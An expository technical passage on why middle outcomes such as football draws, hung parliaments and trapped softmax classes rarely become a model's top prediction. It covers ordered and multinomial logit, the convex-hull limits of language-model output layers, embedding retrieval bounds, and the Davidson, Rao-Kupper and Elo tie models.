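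The first section's 1,000 matches between equal teams include 900 ordinary ones (38/24/38) and 100 draw-prone ones (20/60/20). If an ordered logit had a variable that identified the draw-prone matches perfectly, it would have to lower the log odds of both a home win and an away win by 0.90 to predict them correctly. But the variable has a single coefficient, which raises the log odds of one side winning by as much as it lowers the other's. Since the two sides are symmetric in these data, the best-fitting coefficient is exactly zero, and the model gives every match 36.2/27.6/36.2, the same forecast it would give without the variable.

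The usual alternative is a nominal model, which ignores the order of the outcomes. The standard nominal model, multinomial logit, gives each outcome its own score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the draw's score is fixed at zero, each variable has one coefficient for the home win and another for the away win, and both can be negative. Given the same variable, this model recovers 38/24/38 and 20/60/20 and ranks the draw first in the 100 matches where it is most likely.

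The extra coefficients make little difference if the only input is the gap in strength. Suppose the draw's score is fixed at zero, the home win's is a + bx and the away win's is a − bx, where x is the gap. The draw leads only when both other scores are negative, which requires a to be below zero. That happens only if equal teams draw more than a third of the time. A draw rate of 25% between equal teams gives a = 0.41, so the draw never leads. Switching from an ordered to a nominal model therefore doesn't produce predicted draws unless the data include something that distinguishes draw-prone matches from others.

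An ordered model can also use a draw signal if its thresholds depend on the match. Bet365's odds for Paraguay v Australia, which put the draw at 43%, correspond to a half-width of c = 0.93. A model could use a half-width near 0.5 for ordinary fixtures and one near 0.9 when a draw suits both teams.

The Brant test checks whether the single coefficient is adequate by fitting a separate regression at each threshold and testing whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. In *Strategic Play and Home Advantage*, the p-value was 0.76, so the test found no sign of a major violation. A variable that strongly signals draws would tend to fail the test because it would have opposite effects at the two thresholds.

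### Why accuracy hardly changes

Despite the flaw, Hvattum found no substantial difference in predictive accuracy between ordered and multinomial logit. This is probably because strong draw signals are rare and weak ones improve an average score very little.

Suppose a variable splits matches into two equal groups, with draw rates of 28% and 22%. Log loss, a standard measure of forecast error, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. For football models it is usually between 0.9 and 1, and knowing the group would reduce it by only about 0.0024. Knowing the group also wouldn't change any top prediction, because the most likely of three results must have a probability of at least 1/3, and 28% is below that.

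Csurilla and Csató found similar results in 2026. They chose ordered probit as their main model but repeated the forecasts with multinomial logit, because ordered probit's common coefficients restrict how the inputs can affect the probability of a draw. On 600 later matches, with both strength measures included, the ordered model had a log loss of 0.926 and the multinomial model 0.929. Their top predictions were right in 56.0% and 56.2% of matches, a difference of one match. With Elo ratings alone, the multinomial model was right in about four more matches but had a slightly worse log loss.

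The inputs to those models contained little information that could give the multinomial form an advantage. Csurilla and Csató point out that in the second leg of a knockout tie, a draw or even a narrow defeat may be enough to go through, but the inputs do not include the first-leg score. They do include whether the match belongs to the group or the knockout stage, but in the ordered model this variable can only shift the prediction towards one team or the other. Near-identical accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the two forms would compare if the inputs included a good predictor of draws.

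The same caution applies to *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018), which combines each of four ways of estimating team strength with two treatments of draws, an ordered model and Davidson's model, which has a separate tie parameter. With the same strength estimate, the two treatments' ranked probability scores, which measure the squared error of the cumulative probabilities, never differed by more than 0.0004 on the test matches. Accuracy differed by up to 2.4 percentage points, but neither treatment was consistently better. In both models, however, the chance of a draw depends only on the gap in strength, so they should score similarly.

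Bookmakers' odds are a better test because the odds on a draw indicate how likely it is. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* fitted both kinds of model to odds for 90,014 matches. The ordered logit had the higher log loss at all five bookmakers, by between 0.0012 and 0.0017. With Bet365's odds, it scored 1.0072 and the multinomial 1.0057. This consistent but small gap fits Hvattum's argument that the ordered model wastes some of the information about draws, and the finding that the waste has little effect.

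Both models also got the total number of draws about right, as the previous section mentioned, but this is close to automatic. Fitting a multinomial logit with an intercept for each outcome makes its draw probabilities add up to exactly the number of draws in the fitting data, and the free thresholds of an ordered logit have nearly the same effect. The right total is therefore no evidence that a model can tell which matches will be drawn. A wrong total also doesn't prove that a model is worse overall, since the paper's own method implied significantly too few draws at four of the five bookmakers but had a lower log loss than both rivals at all five.

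### When a hung parliament can come first

A hung parliament, in which no party has a majority, is the middle category on a scale that runs from a large majority for one main party to a large majority for the other. If the forecast error in the seat lead, the number of seats separating the two parties, is normal with standard deviation σ, the probit calculation applies. A hung parliament is most likely when the forecast is at the centre of the no-majority band, but even then its probability exceeds 1/3 only if the band is wider than 2 × 0.431σ, or about 0.86σ.

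The width of the band depends on how many seats the smaller parties hold. In the British House of Commons, which has had 650 seats since 2010, a party needs 326 for a majority. If the smaller parties have T seats, neither main party has a majority when the lead is T or less, so the band runs from −T to T, about 2T seats wide.

In 1951 the smaller parties won only 9 of the 625 seats. A hung parliament, with a band of 18 seats, could rank first only if σ was below about 21. Few forecasters could have claimed such precision, so a hung parliament, like a football draw, would rarely have been the top prediction. In 2017 the smaller parties won 71 seats, and the resulting band of 142 can rank first whenever σ is below about 165, which would be an enormous error for a forecast made on the eve of an election. A modern forecast of a close British election can therefore easily have a hung parliament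 as its top prediction, and a model that never does so is probably forecasting a clear winner.

### Treating constituencies as independent

To get σ, a forecaster has to combine the uncertainty in hundreds of contests. Treating them as independent makes the total look far more certain than it is, because it assumes that their errors largely cancel out. But if the polls understate a party's support across the country, the forecast will be wrong in the same direction in most of the close constituencies.

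Suppose party A and party B each have an even chance of winning each of 150 marginal constituencies, and every other seat is safe. If the contests are independent, the number of marginals A wins has a variance of 150/4 = 37.5 and a standard deviation of 6.1 seats. If the results in any two marginals have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 37.5 × (1 + 149 × 0.2) = 1,155, and the standard deviation rises to 34 seats.

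The table gives the approximate chance of a hung parliament for two versions of this election. Smaller parties hold 80 seats in both, and the versions differ only in the number of safe seats each main party has.

| Expected seats for A | Hung parliament, independent contests | Hung parliament, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 310 | 99% | 65% |
| 340 | 1% | 33% |

The independence assumption makes a likely hung parliament look almost certain and an unlikely one look almost impossible. It doesn't change the top prediction in either row, because that depends mainly on whether A's expected total is above or below 326, as long as B has little chance of a majority. But it harms calibration, giving a probability of 1% to a result that should happen about one time in three.

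### The British elections of 2015 and 2017

Forecasts for the two elections were wrong in opposite directions. In their final forecast for 2015, the political scientists Chris Hanretty, Benjamin Lauderdale and Nick Vivyan predicted 278 seats for the Conservatives and 267 for Labour, with a hung parliament almost certain. The Conservatives won 330 seats and a majority. The final polls put the two parties about level, but the Conservatives finished more than six points ahead, so the error was common to constituencies across the country.

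With independent contests and a standard deviation of 6.1 seats, as in the example, an error of 52 seats would be practically impossible. With a standard deviation of 34, it is about 1.5 standard deviations, and the same forecast would have given probabilities of about 88% for a hung parliament, 8% for a Conservative majority and 4% for a Labour majority. A hung parliament was a reasonable top prediction given those polls, but the forecasters were far too sure of it, even though they had allowed for some national error.

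In 2017 most forecasters expected a Conservative majority. The website Electoral Calculus predicted 358 seats, but the party won 317 and lost its majority. With a standard deviation of 34 seats, a forecast of 358 implies about a 17% chance of a hung parliament. With a standard deviation of 6.1 seats, the chance is less than one in ten million. But the polling company YouGov ranked a hung parliament first. Its model estimated the vote in each constituency from a large national survey and the characteristics of the local population. Its final figure for the Conservatives was 302 seats.

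## Softmax classifiers and classes that cannot win

Ordered models put every outcome on one scale. Most machine-learning classifiers instead give each class its own score and rank the highest-scoring class first. A class can still be unable to rank first, either because of how the scores are fitted or because the model has too few features to separate the classes.

### Masking in least-squares classification

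Take three classes of equal size, with a single input x that is −1 for every case in the left class, 0 in the middle class and 1 in the right class. A least-squares classifier codes membership of each class as 1 and non-membership as 0, fits a straight line to each set of codes, and picks the class whose line is highest. The fitted lines are:

left: 1/3 − x/2

middle: 1/3

right: 1/3 + x/2

The middle class's line is flat at 1/3 because a rise in x first moves a case into the middle class and then out of it, and the two effects cancel. One of the outer lines is above 1/3 everywhere except at x = 0, where all three tie. So the middle class never leads, even though x determines the class of every case.

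Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman call this **masking** in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. It arises naturally when there are many classes and few inputs, according to *Linear Regression of an Indicator Matrix*, a set of online study notes on the book.

Masking also depends on how common the middle class is. If its share of the cases is m and the other two classes split the rest equally, the middle line is flat at m, and it leads when |x| < 3m − 1. A middle class with 25% of the cases therefore never leads, and a middle class with 40% leads only when x is within 0.2 of zero. The boundaries fall at ±0.5, midway between the centres, only when the middle class has half of the cases.

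A linear rule can separate these classes, so the failure comes from the fitting method. Assigning each case to the nearest centre c is the same as picking the highest value of 2cx − c². For centres at −1, 0 and 1, the scores are −2x − 1, 0 and 2x − 1. These are also straight lines, and the middle one is highest whenever |x| is below 0.5. Least squares gives different lines because it fits the scores to the codes 0 and 1, whether or not the right class ends up with the highest score.

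A common fix is to add x² as a second input. The fitted curves then pass through the codes exactly, with 1 − x² for the middle class and (x² ± x)/2 for the others, and the middle class scores highest when |x| is below 2/3. With K classes in a row, the worst case needs powers up to K − 1. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of inputs, because the model also needs products of different inputs. Five classes and ten inputs require 1,001 terms.

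### The middle class and its bias

A softmax classifier turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose three classes have scores −x, b and x, where x is the input. The weights, which multiply x, are −1, 0 and 1, and the constant b is the middle class's bias.

Suppose the outer classes score x and −x and the middle class scores b. The higher outer score is |x|, so the middle class leads when |x| < b. If b is zero or negative, it never leads. At x = 0 its probability is e^b/(e^b + 2), which exceeds 1/3 only when b is positive. If the outer classes have biases too, the middle class needs a bias above their average to lead for any x.

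Unlike least squares, softmax training can learn such a bias. With weights of −10, 0 and 10 and a middle bias of 5, the boundaries fall at ±0.5. The middle class gets 98.7% at x = 0, and the right class gets 99.3% at x = 1. But when the classes overlap, the bias that fits the data may well be negative, which is why the previous section's multinomial logit never ranked the draw first when its only input was the gap in strength. (The tie parameter of a paired-comparison model is a bias of this kind, and softmax models of voters' choices can give one to a centre candidate.)

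### Classes inside the convex hull

With several features, each class i has a list of weights, or weight vector, w_i. Its score for an input vector x is the dot product w_i·x (the sum of each weight times the matching feature), plus any bias. A language model's last layer works like this. The rest of the network turns the preceding text into a vector of perhaps a few thousand features, and the last layer scores each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) that could come next.

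The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. If a softmax classifier has no biases, a class whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other classes' weight vectors can never be the top prediction.

The proof takes two lines. Any point in the hull is a weighted average of the other classes' vectors, so w_m = Σ λ_i w_i, where the λ_i are at least zero and add up to 1. It follows that

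w_m·x = Σ λ_i (w_i·x) ≤ the largest w_i·x,

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. Whatever the input, at least one other class has a score as high as class m's. The converse is also true. If the vector lies outside the hull, a flat boundary separates it from all the others, and an input pointing straight across that boundary puts the class first.

The same average gives the class's probability exactly. Without biases, that probability is a weighted geometric mean of the other classes' probabilities, the product of each p_i raised to the power λ_i. A class halfway between two others therefore has probability √(p₁p₂), and one at the centre of a triangle of three others never gets more than 25%.

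An average cannot be below the smallest of its numbers either, so a class inside the hull can never come last, and its score always falls between those of other classes.

Grivas and colleagues illustrate the geometry with four classes and two features. Three weight vectors form a triangle, and the fourth lies inside it. Four classes can be ranked in 24 ways, but this model can produce only 12 of them. The inputs for which two classes tie form a straight line through the origin, and four classes make six pairs, so there are six lines. These cut the plane into 12 sectors, each with its own ranking, and the fourth class comes first in none of them. If the fourth vector moved outside the triangle so that the four formed a quadrilateral, the model would still have 12 rankings, but each class would come first in some of them.

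Adding features makes it harder for a class to be trapped, because the other vectors have to surround it in every direction. With three classes on one axis, one is always in the middle. With two features, the three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and every class can then lead without any bias term. In general, K − 1 features are enough for each of K classes to be able to lead, provided their vectors are in no special arrangement. The x² term works the same way, by giving the middle class a second direction in which to differ from the others.

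### What biases change

Biases shift the lines on which classes tie, so they no longer all pass through the origin. In the example with four classes and two features, the six lines cut the plane into 18 regions, so 18 of the 24 rankings become possible. Twelve of the regions extend to infinity, and the six new ones are enclosed.

A class whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others can lead only in a bounded region of feature space. Suppose three classes have zero bias and weight vectors of length 1 in evenly spaced directions in the plane, while a fourth has a zero weight vector and a bias of 0.5. The fourth class leads only inside a triangle centered on the origin, with corners at a distance of 1. If the network's feature vectors are always longer than 1 in practice, the fourth class will never be the top prediction, although the formula allows it.

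A class vector inside the hull can usually be written as a weighted average of the other vectors in many ways. Applying each set of weights to the other biases gives a corresponding average bias. For any number of classes, the class can lead if and only if its own bias is higher than all of these averages. Three classes on a line have only one such average, the mean of the two outer biases. A class outside the hull can lead whatever its bias, but if its bias is low, it may need a very long feature vector to do so.

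*Stolen Probability*, the 2020 paper that raised this problem for language models, treated biases as unimportant because they change a word's probability relative to its rivals only by a constant factor. That factor can put a word first, but in one of the paper's models the biases made the problem slightly worse on average, because they averaged −0.13 for words judged to be inside the hull and 0.02 for the rest.

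### A linear program that settles the question

The exact test that Grivas and colleagues introduced is a linear program, which maximizes a quantity under linear constraints. For a class t, it looks for an input x and a radius r:

maximize r, subject to

(w_i − w_t)·x + r‖w_i − w_t‖ ≤ b_t − b_i for every other class i,

−100 ≤ x_j ≤ 100 for every feature j, and r > 0.

If r were zero, each of the first constraints would require class t to score at least as high as class i. The term with r, where ‖w_i − w_t‖ is the length of the difference between the two vectors, extends this requirement to every point within distance r of x. If the program has a solution, x is an input that puts class t first, and r is how far the input can move before the class may lose its lead. If there is no solution, no input within the limits puts class t first. The limits of ±100 are included because a network's features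 are never arbitrarily large.

For the three-class softmax with scores −x, b and x, the constraints reduce to x + r ≤ b and −x + r ≤ b. The best solution is x = 0 and r = b, so the program succeeds exactly when b is positive.

The linear program is slow with more than about a thousand classes, so Grivas and colleagues run a quick search first. Each class's search starts with that class's own weight vector as the input. If another class ranks first, the search reflects the input across the boundary where the two classes tie, repeating this up to 2,500 times. Most tokens reach first place within a few steps, and only the rest go to the linear program. The whole study took three days on a desktop processor.

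### Small models in 2020, public models in 2022

*Stolen Probability* had no exact test for models of realistic size, so it used an approximate detector. In a ten-dimensional check, the detector was almost always right when it placed a word inside the hull, but it found only 68% of the words that were inside. The paper applied the detector to small language models trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the results for one type, a recurrent network called AWD-LSTM. For each word, the paper recorded the highest probability the word received in the training text, then averaged these maximums over the top 500 words in each group. The trigram model, which has no word vectors, estimates probabilities by counting three-word sequences.

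| Features | Words judged inside the hull | Their average highest probability | The same, trigram model | Other words, AWD-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 20.7% | 44.3% |
| 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 15.6% | 89.2% |
| 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 12.5% | 99.0% |

The comparison somewhat favors the trigram model because it uses the training text, and a model based on counts can store rare phrases from that text. But the trigram model also helped on new text. Combining it with a stronger language model reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, from 646 to 307 for words inside the hull. Perplexity for all words together fell only from 67.4 to 67.0 because the words inside the hull are rare.

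The number of trapped words fell as the number of features rose. Grivas and colleagues found none in the seven language models they tested, including BERT and GPT-2. The 13 affected translation models all came from a single collection of 32, with 512 features each. Most of the affected tokens were single characters, and only two were word stems. One of these, "erecti", appeared mainly in misspellings and rare medical terms. The models could usually build the same words from other fragments.

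The number of features in real models helps explain why trapped classes are so rare. With 10,000 classes and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect no trapped classes beyond about 30 features, and real models have hundreds or thousands. Training can still produce an unfavourable arrangement of weights. In three translation models that differed only in their random starting weights, the quick search failed on 8, 3 and 366 tokens, although the linear program then showed that all of these could come first. Rare tokens were the hardest to put first. The study considered only the single most likely token at each step, whereas translation systems usually keep several candidate sentences, and it did not test whether trapped tokens matter in those systems.

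*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more transformer language models and again found no token that could never rank first.

### What a mixture of softmaxes repairs

Another limit of the softmax layer, the **softmax bottleneck**, concerns the whole distribution. A model with d features cannot match every set of next-word probabilities. If its log probabilities are put in a table with a row for each context and a column for each word, the table has a rank of at most d + 1, which means that d + 1 of the columns determine all the others. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proposed computing several softmaxes from different feature vectors and averaging their probabilities. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the features, so the rank is no longer limited to d + 1.

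A class inside the hull still cannot win in this mixture. In the three-class example without biases, the middle class has probability √(p₁p₂) in each softmax. The average of these geometric means is never more than the geometric mean of the averages (a case of Hölder's inequality), so one of the outer classes is at least as likely as the middle one in the mixture too. The argument extends to any number of classes, and to biases too low to put the class first in a single softmax. It requires only that all the softmaxes use the same weight vectors and biases, as they do in the 2017 design.

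The mixture models in *Stolen Probability* still had between 2,009 and 4,631 words that the detector judged to be inside the hull, but the mixture raised these words' probabilities. With 200 features, their highest probabilities averaged 40%, compared with 0.113% for the single softmax. A word can't exceed 50% if another word is always at least as likely, so an average as high as 40% suggests that the detector misjudged some of the words.

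If each softmax has its own weight vectors, the middle class can win. Suppose one softmax gives the three classes 50%, 45% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 45% and 50%. The middle class is second in both, but it is first in their average, which is 27.5%, 45% and 27.5%.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a count of the tokens that cannot come first in the large language models of 2025 and 2026. Recent research has instead examined how much the last layer limits these models, and most of it finds that the layer's form allows far more than training achieves.

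*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two features are enough to let any token come first, with a probability arbitrarily close to the correct one, however large the vocabulary. This is plausible because points on a circle are all corners of their convex hull. If each token has its own position on the circle, it scores highest when the feature vector points towards it. But the margins would be tiny. With 50,000 tokens evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the feature vector would need a length of more than 100 million to put one token's score 1 point above its neighbours' scores.

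Godey and Artzi argue that the last layer mainly harms learning. During training, an error signal called the gradient passes back from the token scores to the rest of the network, and the last layer compresses it from tens of thousands of dimensions to a few thousand. In five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this compression removed 95–99% of the signal, measured by its length. They also trained models on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A network with 576 features can represent this language perfectly, but with 131,072 symbols it failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried. So a token that can in principle rank first may never do so because the network doesn't learn the necessary feature vector.

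*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a last layer with random weights can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the top tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares a model's output with the frequencies of next tokens in its training text. A table of rank 2,560, the number of features in the largest model tested, could reproduce the sampled frequencies well, but the model itself matched them less closely. A table of this rank may not reproduce a larger sample well, since more contexts are harder to fit.

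Representing a tie among several tokens takes more features than representing a single winner. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) prove that 2k features are enough to represent every distribution in which k tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. For k = 1 this gives two features, as on the circle. By this measure, a model with 4,096 features can represent even splits among about 2,000 tokens. But the proof assumes that the rest of the network can supply ideal feature vectors, and they also find that more ambiguous distributions take longer to learn.

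### When the prediction is a set of labels

Trapped classes are a greater problem when a model can assign several labels at once. A hospital's coding software, for example, may have to attach a dozen diagnoses to one report. Such a model usually decides yes or no for each label separately, with a yes for label i if w_i·x is positive. The prediction is the combination of these answers, so n labels give 2^n possible predictions.

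Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, use a classical formula to count the combinations that d features can produce when the weight vectors are in no special arrangement:

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three labels and two features give 6 of the 8 combinations, because three lines through the origin cut the plane into six sectors. Biases raise this only to 7. With 20 labels and 5 features, fewer than 1% of the million or so combinations are possible. The share depends only on n and d, so training can choose which combinations to keep but not how many.

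Most of the missing combinations would never be needed, but some are. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez trained a model with 50 features on MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records with 8,921 possible codes. One report in the test data had seven codes that the model could not assign together for any input. Using a linear program like the one for single classes, they checked the test sets of MIMIC-III and two other collections, one of biomedical abstracts and one of photographs. Every combination in the test data was possible with more than 200 features, but a growing share became impossible as the number of features fell below that.

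They also built an output layer that guarantees every combination of up to k labels is a possible output, including combinations that never appear in the training data. It places the labels around a circle and fixes the weights to sines and cosines of their positions, so the scores form a wave around the circle. With 2k + 1 features, the wave can be positive at any set of up to k labels and negative at all the others. Multiplying together a factor 1 − cos(t − t_i) for each chosen position t_i gives a product that is zero at the chosen labels and positive at the others. Reversing its sign and adding a very small constant then makes the scores positive only at the chosen labels.

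The guaranteed regions may be too small to be useful. As the number of labels grows, each combination's region shrinks, and a slight change in the features can alter the prediction. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez therefore added ordinary trainable weights alongside the fixed ones. The resulting layer matched or beat the usual one on F1, which rewards finding the right labels and penalizes wrong ones. In some cases it did so with half as many trainable weights.

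### Sets of documents that a search cannot return

Embedding-based search represents each document and query as a vector and returns the k documents whose dot products with the query are highest. The documents correspond to classes. If the vectors' lengths aren't adjusted, a document whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others can never rank first. Most systems scale all vectors to length 1, which puts the documents on a sphere. Every distinct document is then a corner of the hull and can rank first for some query, but this doesn't ensure that every pair or larger set of documents can be returned together.

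Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit for searches with a safety margin. Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores all of them at least 2γ above the rest. Take the queries for two different sets. The first query prefers some document i to some document j by 2γ, and the second prefers j to i by as much, which is possible only if the queries are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

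C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, being able to return any pair of documents takes at least 12 dimensions, and being able to return any set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Commercial search engines often use fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues then built a deliberately simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The correct documents all come from the same set of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. The best single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their first 100 results. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the 46 documents and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

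Dimension is probably not the reason for these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, while the models that failed had 1,024 or more. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) recall an older theorem that 2k + 1 dimensions (five for pairs) are enough to return every set of k documents from a collection of any size, if any margin will do. The margin this construction guarantees can be too small to use in practice, at about 10^(−25) for pairs from a million documents. But Bangachev and colleagues also prove that the best possible margin needs only on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, where n is the number of documents, so the requirement grows very slowly with the size of the collection.

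In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two explanations on 20 existing datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched for the best vector for each query, using linear inequalities much like those in the test for trapped classes. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. The trained models that turn a query's text into a vector rarely retrieved more than 50%, and many retrieved less than 25%.

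After further training on LIMIT, one of these models, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, had a perfect score on the training queries but only 6.8% on new ones, even though the correct answers came from the same 46 documents. A model that can match individual words, because it stores a separate vector for each word of a document, reached 99.8%. In these tests, the single-vector models could have returned almost all the correct sets but had not learned to do so.

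## Ties in paired-comparison and rating models

A paired-comparison model gives each competitor a strength and uses two competitors' strengths to calculate how likely one is to beat the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews the model's uses in sport, social choice, psychometrics and machine learning. The best-known version has no tie outcome. Its two classic extensions each add one number, the tie parameter, whose size determines whether a tie can ever be the top prediction.

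### Two ways to add a tie

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. If competitors A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = a/(a + b).

A competitor with twice the strength of another therefore wins two thirds of the time. The two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, so a tie has zero probability. An analyst with tied results has to drop them, count each as half a win for both sides, or change the model.

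Roger Davidson changed it in 1970. His model sets the probability of a tie at ν times the geometric mean of the two sides' chances of winning (the square root of their product), which gives

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)).

When two competitors are equally strong (a = b), each wins with probability 1/(2 + ν) and they tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so a tie is more likely than either side winning only if ν is above 1. When A is stronger, a tie is the most likely outcome if ν√(ab) exceeds a, which means the strength ratio a/b must be below ν². Since that ratio is at least 1, a tie is never the single most likely outcome when ν is 1 or less.

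This is the three-class softmax of the previous section in different notation. Dividing every term by √(ab) and taking logarithms gives scores of x, ln ν and −x, where x is half the logarithm of a/b. The tie's bias is ln ν, which is positive exactly when ν exceeds 1.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper had proposed a different extension in 1967. Their idea was that a judge cannot tell two competitors apart when the difference between them is below some threshold. To win, a competitor must in effect beat a rival whose strength has been multiplied by θ, a number of at least 1:

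P(A wins) = a/(a + θb)

P(B wins) = b/(b + θa)

In the Rao-Kupper model, two equal competitors each win with probability 1/(1 + θ) and tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so a tie is the most likely outcome only if θ exceeds 2. The model is an ordered logit with half-width c = ln θ, so θ > 2 is the same as the earlier condition c > ln 2. For unequal competitors, a tie is the most likely outcome when the ratio of the stronger competitor's strength to the weaker's is below θ − 2/θ.

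Davidson's model with ν = 1.5 and Rao and Kupper's with θ = 2.5 both give equal competitors a 42.9% chance of a tie, but their tie probabilities differ when one side is stronger.

| Strength ratio | Davidson, ν = 1.5 (win / tie / loss) | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2.5 (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% / 42.9% / 28.6% | 28.6% / 42.9% / 28.6% |
| 2 | 39.1% / 41.4% / 19.5% | 44.4% / 38.9% / 16.7% |
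| 4 | 50.0% / 37.5% / 12.5% | 61.5% / 29.4% / 9.1% |

At a ratio of 2, the tie is Davidson's top prediction but not Rao and Kupper's. The cut-off ratios are 2.25 and 1.7. (Part of the difference is a matter of units, because the same pair of competitors would get different strength ratios when each model is fitted to their results.)

If equal teams draw 25% of the time, as in the earlier football examples, ν is only 2/3 and θ only 5/3.

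### The draw model hidden in Elo ratings

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess in the late 1950s. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses it, and since 2018 football's governing body, FIFA, has used a version of it to rank national teams. Before a game, the system turns the rating gap D into an expected score,

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

After the game, the player's rating changes by K(S − E), where K sets the size of the step, S is the player's score (1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss) and E is the expected score. E equals the Bradley-Terry probability of winning when draws are impossible. The system doesn't give the probability of a draw when they are possible.

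Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked backwards to find the probabilities that would justify the update. Maximum likelihood is the standard method of choosing parameters that make the observed results as probable as possible. They showed that Elo's rule takes a small step towards the maximum-likelihood ratings after each game, provided that the outcomes have these probabilities:

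P(win) = E²

P(draw) = 2E(1 − E)

P(loss) = (1 − E)²

The model is equivalent to playing two independent half-games and calling the game a draw if each player wins one. The average score is E² + E(1 − E) = E, as required. Apart from a change of scale, this is Davidson's model with ν = 2.

Two equal players have E = 1/2, so the hidden model gives each a 25% chance of winning and the draw a 50% chance. The draw is the most likely outcome as long as 2E(1 − E) is greater than E², that is, as long as the stronger player's E is below 2/3. On the chess scale, this covers every game with a rating gap of less than 120 points. FIFA's formula uses 600 in place of 400, so the draw would be the most likely outcome in any match between teams less than about 181 points apart.

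For football, the model would rank the draw first in every close match, although only about a quarter of matches end in draws. This is the opposite of the error in earlier sections, where the draw is never ranked first. Szczecinski and Djebbi estimate the tie parameter from a league's draw rate, as twice the share of draws divided by the share of decisive matches. For the ten Premier League seasons from 2009–10 to 2018–19, the estimates run from 0.42 to 0.77. They are slightly low because a league's draw rate includes uneven matches, which end in draws less often.

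The error affects only someone who takes the hidden probabilities literally. An expected score of 50% is just as compatible with 37.5% for each side and 25% for the draw, so a forecaster can keep the Elo ratings and attach a different draw model. Szczecinski and Djebbi tested both options, using the first half of each season to let the ratings settle and the second half to score the forecasts. The hidden model, with ν = 2, produced particularly poor forecasts. Ordinary Elo ratings with a ν = 1 draw model did much better, averaging a log loss of 0.982 over the ten seasons. A modified Elo rule with ν = 0.7 throughout averaged 0.973, and Bet365's odds averaged 0.948.

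Szczecinski and Djebbi nevertheless recommend ν = 1 over 0.7, partly because they find it counterintuitive that a slightly stronger home team should be more likely to lose than to draw. They give 42% for a home win, 20% for a draw and 38% for an away win as an example of a forecast to avoid, but that ordering is reasonable because, as seen in the goal models, a draw is usually the least likely result between well-matched football teams. Setting ν = 1 also predicted less well in the two seasons with the fewest draws, 2013–14 and 2018–19, with a log loss of 0.96 compared with 0.93 for ν = 0.7. At ν = 1, a draw can at best share first place, and only when the teams are exactly equal.

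### Should draws change the strength ratio?

Elo's half-point rule treats two draws as equivalent to a win and a loss, but Davidson's model doesn't. It keeps the Bradley-Terry property that the ratio of two sides' strengths equals the ratio of their chances of winning, whatever the chance of a draw. The statistician Herbert David questioned this property in a standard textbook on paired comparisons, and two papers from 2025 take opposite views of it.

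Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, objects to Davidson's model with an example. Suppose A beats B 48-24 over 72 games, with half a point each for a draw. If there were no draws, the model estimates a strength ratio of 48/24 = 2. If A won 32 games, B won 8 and 32 were drawn, the score is the same, but the estimate is 32/8 = 4. In an extreme case, a match with one win, four draws and no losses has a score of only 3-2 but an infinite estimated ratio. Edwards argues that many draws between two players suggest they are close in strength, and that the same score should lead to the same assessment.

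*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) treats the property as an advantage because it ensures that adding a third outcome does not distort the comparison of wins with losses.

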